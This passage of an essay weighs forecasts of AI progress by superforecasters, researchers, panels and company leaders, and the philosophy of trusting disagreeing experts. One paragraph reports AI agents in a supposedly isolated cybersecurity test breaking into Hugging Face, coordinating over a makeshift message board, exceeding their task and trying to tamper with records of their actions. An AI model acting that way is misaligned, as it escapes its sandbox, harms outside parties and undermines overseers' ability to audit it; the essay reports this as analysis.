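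Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a test with much shorter deadlines. In August 2021 he commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, by the end of June 2022. The best model solved about 50%, a score they had not expected until 2025. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts surprisingly high, so asking him instead would not have helped.

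### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, just as that MATH result came out. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, so they were a much broader group than model builders.

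Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts and asked for new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

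On AI, the experts were closer. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
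| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

If the Olympiad question is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters' is 0.955. Both scores are terrible, and the experts' lead looks small. The log scores, 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters, show the difference better here because they reflect that the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely. The experts' forecast was still not good by either measure.

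The experts' forecasts did better on all four questions in the table, but all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. A person who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong, and a person who overestimated it might have got them all right. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If they all reflect the same surprise, the evidence is worth about as much as one question, or between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right figure is probably closer to that than to 65 to 1.

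The climate questions give another reason for caution. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study. If that explains part of the pattern, the AI experts were more accurate partly because their field boomed.

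Most participants also did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed recent trends would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters, but the median still didn't beat simple extrapolation.

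The organisers had hoped to learn whether people who are accurate about the next few years hold distinctive views about the distant future, but they found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. We therefore can't use the tournament's results to decide whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists about AI's long-term dangers. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

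### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys, which Grace leads, cover people who have published at leading AI conferences. They show what researchers believe but rarely ask other groups the same questions.

Asking researchers for a year instead of a probability moved their estimates by 17 years, as described earlier, but another change of wording moved them by 69. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A journalist could report either date as the experts' view.

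Sarma and colleagues also note that the median date for general AI moved from 2061 in the survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 one. They ask whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing the old habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years. The habit doesn't fit the first survey well, because researchers answered it in 2016, when 2061 was 45 years away. It does fit the second, in which 2047 was 24 years away, but the appearance of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a simpler explanation.

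The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach a series of narrower milestones, such as particular games and practical tasks. In 2023 Patrick Levermore scored their answers and found that they had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive correspondingly sooner. So they judged the overall pace well, but they were much less accurate about which milestones would be reached, since their score was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% throughout.

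Researchers appear to have since badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years.

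### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who have been answering monthly surveys since June 2025. The panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys.

The four expert groups gave very similar forecasts. The organisers compared each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress, which gave 408 comparisons. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, and it is hard to interpret because the comparisons involve the same people and related questions.

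However, disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Whether someone was an economist or a computer scientist was little help in predicting which quarter they were in.

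The results don't show that people who train the leading models forecast like everybody else, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at the five leading companies the organisers named (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and some of the 20 may not train models at all. If those 20 gave an event a 60% chance on average and the other 56 gave it 40%, the industry average would be about 45%. Comparing that average with the economists' would hide most of the 20-point difference within the industry group.

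#### The 23% result

The panel's most quoted result needed correcting. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030 and at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the one with rapid progress. But they had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030.

The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will be the most popular choice, or that it will come true. A member who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even if she thought it had no chance of being the most popular choice. The organisers changed the wording in November 2025, after readers pointed out the problem. The corrected result is that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely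 resembled the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one.

#### Early results

Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 it predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question cannot resolve below 33%.

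A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The new model therefore added less to what AI could do than a jump from one problem to five suggests. The forecast was still much too low for the question the panel had asked.

In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before the survey closed METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was close to what all three groups had expected after about eight months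 of progress, and their forecasts differed little.

By June 2026 the panel had reached its ninth wave, on risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters both thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. We won't be able to score that forecast for a long time.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Participants in a less formal test predicted benchmark results more accurately. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited readers to predict AI's progress during 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

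| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
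| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, though the announcement of OpenAI's o3 had made some of them easier by raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. The organisers later updated the figures that respondents saw.

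The forecasts about the wider world were worse. The respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date. With the correct figure and a tripling, the fastest growth that many respondents mentioned, the forecast would still have been only about $19 billion. The respondents also expected public concern to grow much more than it did.

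They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings went up, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but these forecasts were much less accurate than the ones about benchmarks.

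People who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's scores well without having special insight into when general AI will arrive. The 2022 tournament suggested the same about long-term risk.

These respondents volunteered through a newsletter and social media, so they aren't a representative sample of any profession. But they followed AI closely and many were used to forecasting it, which may matter more for predicting benchmark results than being a professor or working at a large company.

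### Todd's scoring of company leaders

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI's risks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He wrote that readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

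The evidence that panels underestimated AI's capabilities is strong. The median LEAP expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, but Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

One of his other examples is weaker than it looks. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. But the panel had shown its members a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues later replaced this with 4.1%, the middle of a wide range. The forecasts were too low because the starting figure was too low. The forecasters had expected the share to double, so they overestimated its growth if the later figures belong to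 the same series, which rose by only about 40%.

Todd also chose the questions after seeing many of the results. Most concern benchmarks and revenue, which tend to rise together when models improve, so, like the tournament's AI questions, they are not fully independent. He says he and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on growth or employment by now. Giving questions about growth and employment equal weight would make the sceptics look better.

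Todd's verdict on the leaders is the hardest part to check. Panel members write down a number, but chief executives mostly make remarks in interviews and essays, so the result depends on which remarks are counted. Amodei's six-month forecast about code took about 18 months to come true at Anthropic, the far end of Todd's range. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and few people would say that it did. The deadline for Amodei's unemployment forecast has not yet passed.

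Whether a forecast is "a little" too optimistic also depends on whether the error is measured as a length of time or as a ratio. If something forecast to take six months takes 18, it is only a year late, but the wait is three times as long. At the same ratio, a five-year forecast would come true after 15 years. Todd's rule describes short forecasts, and there is no good evidence yet that it applies to long ones.

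Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and he says many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Concluding that he was too cautious helps him answer those critics, even though it means admitting an error. He now writes a newsletter about general AI. He is also a member of the LEAP panel and marked his own forecasts. To his credit, he reports that he gave a 7% chance by December 2027 to the kind of mathematical result that OpenAI claimed in September 2026, and he calls that estimate "woefully off".

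Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. He predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt is not a model builder, and one correct forecast can't show whether he had learned something from model builders or was simply an optimist.

### Whether superforecasters should be disqualified

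Todd's results have intensified a debate that began with the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters earned their name by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency, or by doing very well on a public site. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to four things that all happened, which is a poor record. Critics can reasonably argue that people who expect things to stay much as they are do well on geopolitical questions with short deadlines, but that this habit fails when a technology improves as fast as AI has.

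But the same people were as accurate as the experts across the 38 questions, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their four misses on AI were largely the same serious mistake, which the experts also made to a lesser degree.

Superforecasters have also changed their minds since, and they no longer expect slower progress than experts. LEAP asked its members in 2025 and again nine months later to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 and experts by 0.20. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

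Forecasters who change their minds after a surprise can still be wrong the next time, and the new forecasts for the programming benchmark and the time horizon were still too low or about to be. I think the record is a good reason not to prefer superforecasters to AI specialists on capabilities, but not a reason to ignore them, particularly on questions about laws, elections and wars, where they first proved their skill.

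Such questions may come to matter more. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that successful AI forecasters built their reputations when the main uncertainty was technical and they could do well by taking trend lines seriously. Nardo argues that AI's course now depends increasingly on politics, the economy and culture, where these forecasters' methods work less well and their record is worse. The AI Digest results fit this argument. If Nardo is right, both kinds of forecaster will be working partly outside the area where they have been tested, and the best teams may combine them. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that the forecasting group Samotsvety already had more technical expertise than the tournament's superforecasters, but nobody has tested whether that made the group more accurate.

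### The group nobody has tested

None of these tests separately measures how accurately people who train leading models predict AI progress. The tournament's experts came mainly from universities, laboratories and think tanks. The AI Impacts surveys reach anyone who publishes at certain conferences, but staff at the leading companies now publish less of their work. LEAP includes a few such people but reports their forecasts as part of a larger industry group. The economic survey by Karger and colleagues mostly grouped AI employees with policy researchers, and its main forecasts can't be checked until 2030 or later. No large test has reported product builders' forecasts separately either.

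LEAP could partly fill the gap by publishing scores for its 20 members at leading companies, although with so few people only a large difference would be detectable. A proper test would need perhaps a hundred people who have worked on large training runs to answer the same questions as matched outsiders. It would have to separate questions about a person's own company from questions about its rivals, since staff can influence their own company's results. The companies would also have to agree to the test. An honest forecast from someone who has seen an unreleased model could reveal how good the model is, so employees with the most informative forecasts may be the least free to share them.

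## When model builders disagree with one another

A reader who believed only people with hands-on experience would still have to choose among them. Yann LeCun, Andrej Karpathy, Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Geoffrey Hinton have all worked on neural networks, but they disagree about how far today's methods will go, how soon, and how dangerous the result will be.

### Five positions

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On 12 October 2026 he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand and predict the physical world, not from large language models. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He thinks that predicting the next word works well for programming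 and mathematics, but that most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict than language.

LeCun wants to build "world models", which would learn how their surroundings behave and predict the results of their own actions. Sarma and colleagues describe a design he proposed in 2022, which would reduce a scene to an abstract description and predict only how that description will change. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, but a camera's next image has far too many possibilities for that, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion for this work.

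Amodei expects much faster progress from current methods. Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He reasons that models good at programming and research help build better models, and he argued in his September essay that this was already happening.

Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and on self-driving cars at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard. One was that AI agents could not keep learning from experience. He gave the interview before any of the 2026 models came out, so he may have changed his mind.

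On 28 September 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Hinton, now at the University of Toronto, put their names to a paper predicting that AI would do most AI research within a few years. Hinton's earlier forecast about radiologists had failed.

### What 22 authors could agree on

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, as well as economists, policy researchers and a philosopher. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

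The paper is mainly about an explosion driven by better software alone. If AI did all the research, better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, but each further improvement would probably be harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a number called r to compare these two effects. Roughly, r is how many times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

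Suppose the first doubling of research takes a year and the next requires twice as much work. If r is 0.5, the AI workforce has grown by a factor of only 1.4 in the meantime, so the second doubling takes about 17 months. If r is 1.5, the workforce has grown by a factor of 2.8, and the second doubling takes about eight and a half months. Progress therefore slows when r is below 1 and speeds up when it is above 1.

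Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

Several things could hinder an explosion in AI progress. A large training run can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and useful data may run out. A shortage of chips is a particular worry. If researchers must enlarge their experiments in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Scaling laws show that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, but nobody knows whether this holds for most research.

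In October the economist Karthik Tadepalli published a model of the same question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli ran many simulations with different plausible values for the unknown quantities, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. The biggest unknown was how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. A result this close to even does little to show which experts were right.

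The paper says that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It also says that an explosion is possible, and that governments should monitor the automation, develop ways to slow it and prepare for the consequences. The main text gives no probability of an explosion. That may explain how so many people could sign the paper, since someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 60% can both call for preparation.

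The agreement is impressive because it includes people who don't work at AI companies. But people sign papers they already agree with, so 22 signatures are weaker evidence than 22 separate estimates. The authors also rely on much of the same evidence, some of which comes from the companies. Anthropic, for instance, reported that the share of its research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The authors also cite the AI system that Wen and colleagues built to predict which ideas would work, but the researchers it beat had done no better than chance.

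A broader group could agree on much less. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February, concluded that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and almost no outcome could prove that wrong. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts insiders' forecasts, were both senior advisers to the report, though neither had to endorse it.

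### Where the disagreements come from

LeCun and Amodei disagree partly because they define the goal differently. LeCun's idea of human-level intelligence includes learning to drive as quickly as a teenager. The AI that Amodei compares to a Nobel laureate could be a program that runs only in a data centre. If a language model makes major discoveries in biology and mathematics in 2028, while household robots still can't clear a table they haven't seen before, both men could say they had been right.

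Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

Access to different evidence explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Pachocki can see unreleased models, and LeCun, who is outside the large laboratories, presumably can't. But Hinton can't see them either, and he signed the same paper as Pachocki. In *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the organisers say that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

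The deepest dispute is about which research direction will work. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. In October 2025 Karpathy accepted the direction but doubted the speed, whereas LeCun thinks the direction is wrong. Yet in 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer, which is close to Karpathy's date.

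LeCun's argument is also weaker evidence against the September paper than it seems. He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, and AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics. If language models could automate that research, they might discover the world models that LeCun says are missing. Chan and colleagues include new kinds of AI among the software advances they consider. Sarma and colleagues describe a stricter position, that current systems can't make the creative leaps needed to invent their replacements. LeCun would need something like that position to rule out an explosion, and the failure of self-driving cars to match teenagers doesn't establish it.

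Model builders also judge the risks differently. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues treat the incident as a warning about losing control of AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

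LeCun may well be right that OpenAI designed its isolated test environments badly. His second claim is hard to believe, because the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, went beyond their assigned task and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The important disagreement is whether engineers could contain much more capable agents, and the July incident can't settle that.

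Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Two researchers might both think that rapid progress carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, yet disagree about whether avoiding it is worth a ten-year delay in medical research. Experience of training models does not help answer that question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Almost all of them favoured making companies more transparent, but they were split over whether regulators should set "red lines".

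### Whether finer distinctions help

A reader might try to choose between these model builders by comparing their experience more precisely. A good test of experience should change the reader's conclusion, and the reader should be able to apply it without first deciding who is right.

*Present or past involvement.* Preferring people who train large models now would favour Pachocki over LeCun and Hinton. Although this test relies on mostly public facts about employment, it can be biased against sceptics, because researchers who lose faith in a method tend to stop working on it. Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun explained at a conference in July why he had left Meta to build world models and why he considers language models a dead end. If his doubts are the reason he no longer works at a company training large language models, using the test to exclude him presumes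 that those doubts are wrong. The test is fairer for questions about next year's models, where recent experience matters most.

Trusting people who work on a disputed method over those who work on a rival one seems reasonable, but it nearly always favours optimists, because few people spend years on a method they expect to fail. In the 1960s it would have favoured Simon and Minsky, who were badly wrong about programs that followed written rules, and in the 1990s Hinton and LeCun, who were right to persist with neural networks when most of their colleagues preferred other methods. Today it would mean believing Amodei about language models and LeCun about world models. Both could be right about their own methods, so the main effect would be to discount each man's criticism of the other's. Both have a financial reason to make such criticisms, as Sutskever did when he founded a smaller company.

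Preferring technical staff to managers would remove Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and probably LeCun, who is now chairman of his own company. The earliest date would disappear, but Pachocki's view would remain, so the overall verdict would hardly change. The categories are also easy to manipulate. Amodei has done important technical work, having co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. Pachocki does research but also directs other people's, so a reader could call him a scientist or an executive depending on whether they liked his conclusions. To prevent this, the reader could set a rule before looking at anyone's opinion, such as counting only people who have analysed an experiment themselves in the past year, though outsiders can rarely find out who has.

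These tests are more useful for deciding which of a person's claims to believe than for choosing one person to believe about everything.

### Disagreement between equals

Epistemic peers are people who are equally informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when their answers differ.

David Christensen gave the best-known example in 2007. Two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, except that the other got a different answer. Christensen argued that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. The same year, Adam Elga defended giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own.

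Thomas Kelly objected that splitting the difference ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that language models will automate AI research by 2029. One researcher studies the evidence carefully and says 20%, and another misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the careful researcher has made her answer worse. Kelly held in 2005 that she could stay at 20%. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but insisted that the original evidence still counts.

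Christensen replied that the researcher who misread the evidence also feels that he has read it correctly. If each researcher may dismiss the other for reaching the wrong conclusion, neither will ever discover a mistake. Christensen therefore required people to judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed argument. The three tests above have to meet the same requirement.

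That requirement is hard to meet when people disagree about almost everything. Elga discussed two friends who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. Once they set all of those aside, they have little left by which to judge each other as equals, so he thought neither had to move toward the other's view. LeCun and Amodei are in a similar position, since they disagree about language models, the danger of extinction and what the incidents of 2026 meant. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which suggests he does not consider Amodei an epistemic peer.

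On Christensen and Elga's view, an outsider who has no answer of her own and can't tell which expert is more reliable should give them equal weight, so estimates of 80% and 10% would become 45%. This works only if the experts are answering the same question. Averaging Amodei's date for a digital Nobel laureate with LeCun's for human-level intelligence would produce a date that answers neither question. The outsider must also decide whether to count each person separately or to count people who share their evidence and arguments as one. LeCun gets very little weight against the September paper's 22 authors if each person counts separately, and far more if people are grouped.

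Kelly would have her look at the reasons instead, which is good advice if she can judge them. She can check whether the cars LeCun says are missing have arrived, and she can follow the arithmetic about r. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs costing $10 billion or more produce models that handle unfamiliar problems well, or only models that score higher on familiar ones. But she can't tell from outside whether small experiments at OpenAI are still a reliable guide to large ones. On questions like that, she can do little more than stay somewhere between the experts and be ready to change her view.

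## How to weigh conflicting judgements

A reader who takes a position between the experts still has to decide how much weight to give each. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether someone who can't judge a technical question can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such trust blind because a layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can still have reasons to think one expert's case is better. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records.

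### What a layperson can check

Goldman called a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if anyone can. Most statements in an argument between AI researchers are esoteric, such as whether small training runs at OpenAI still predict large ones. But some are exoteric. Anyone can look up METR's time horizons and see that the best-known figures are based on a 50% success rate, a detail that Shumer's essay left out.

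Goldman suggested that a layperson who can't check the premises watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert can debate too. Many people hear AI forecasts on podcasts and television, where debating skill matters a lot, so arguments help mainly when a reader can check a premise.

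Agreement among experts counts most when they reached their views separately. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers agree with him, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

Third-party appraisals such as degrees, prizes and jobs can rule out people with no relevant knowledge, but LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a prize and still disagree. Levy adds that a layperson who doesn't know which expert to trust won't know which appraiser to trust either. An appraisal of a claim is more useful than an appraisal of a person. For example, when METR said that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration, readers could look up the sentence in question.

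On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (The companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study.) A layperson can often find out who pays an AI forecaster. Knowing this helps less when both sides have something to gain, as laboratory staff and newsletter writers do. It also helps less when a whole field shares a bias, because agreement within the field is then no reassurance.

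Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of the five. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would have an eclipse on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. A layperson who sees an astronomer get several such dates right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer is an expert. Benchmark forecasts can be checked in the same way, within months. Since easy questions can inflate anyone's success rate, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, recommends matching forecasters against one another.

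Some predictions can't earn a forecaster a good record even if they are right. A commenter on *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable* points out that a question about human extinction never resolves if extinction happens. A forecaster who gave extinction a high probability could therefore only lose points.

### Levy's objection

Levy accepts that people use all these kinds of evidence, but objects that it helps only those who already trust the right sources. Climate sceptics also cite scientists with excellent credentials, accuse their opponents of chasing grants and dispute the temperature record. To tell which side is applying the tests properly, a layperson would need the expertise that the tests were supposed to replace. The same can happen with AI. Someone who distrusts the companies can take METR's need for access as proof that it isn't independent, while someone who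 trusts them can take it as a reason to believe METR.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman also assumed laypeople are competent and unbiased. They draw on Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people judge what others tell them. Mercier found that people do consider past performance and majority opinion, much as Goldman recommends, but are also more likely to accept messages that fit what they already believe. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful, arguing that people with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe about climate change.

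Levy argues that when a track record is easy to interpret, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. His argument is most persuasive for long-running disputes, which in AI are about the 2040s or extinction. But AI also keeps producing new disputes about next year's models, and the results come soon enough that track records are still worth checking.

### Cooke's classical model

Levy's objection is somewhat weaker if somebody tests the experts, because laypeople then don't have to judge them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to do this in the 1980s. His "classical model" is a procedure for combining human judgements, not an AI model. Public bodies have used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning and an erupting volcano.

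Each expert answers the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and a set of calibration questions, which *Expert Elicitation* defines as items from the experts' own field with known true values. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016 and found Salmonella in 200 of them, a number that 48 experts had to estimate.

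For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the highest. If she is well calibrated, then of the true answers to 20 questions, about one should fall below her lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

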